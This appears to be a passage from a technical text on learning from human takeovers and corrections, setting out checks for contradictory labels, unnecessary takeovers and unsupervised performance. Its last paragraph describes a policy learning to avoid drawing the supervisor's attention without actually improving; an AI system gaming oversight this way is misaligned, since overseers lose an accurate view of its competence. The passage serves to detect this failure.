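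One way to check whether the labels depend on history is to find pairs of nearly identical states and actions with opposite labels, and compare the learner's progress in the steps before each one. If the unacceptable cases mostly follow a stall or a setback, a score based on the current state can't fit them, and more data won't help. Either the score needs features that combine recent progress with the action, or the program should leave the contradictory steps unlabelled.

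In simulation, you can also test whether takeovers were necessary and corrections useful. The first test restarts the run from the moment of each takeover and lets the learner continue alone. If the learner often recovers, many of the unacceptable labels are wrong. The second test compares how long the task takes after the correction with how long it takes when a person demonstrates it from the same state. If the task takes much longer after corrections, you can lower $\lambda$ or use only the corrections that made progress.

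A final check is to let each new policy drive without a supervisor, somewhere safe, measure how often it finishes the task, and plot this next to the number of takeovers in each round. If takeovers become rarer but the policy doesn't finish more often, it is probably learning to behave in ways that don't draw the supervisor's attention. If it does well under supervision but fails alone, it may depend on being rescued. Looking at where it was heading before each takeover can help check this.
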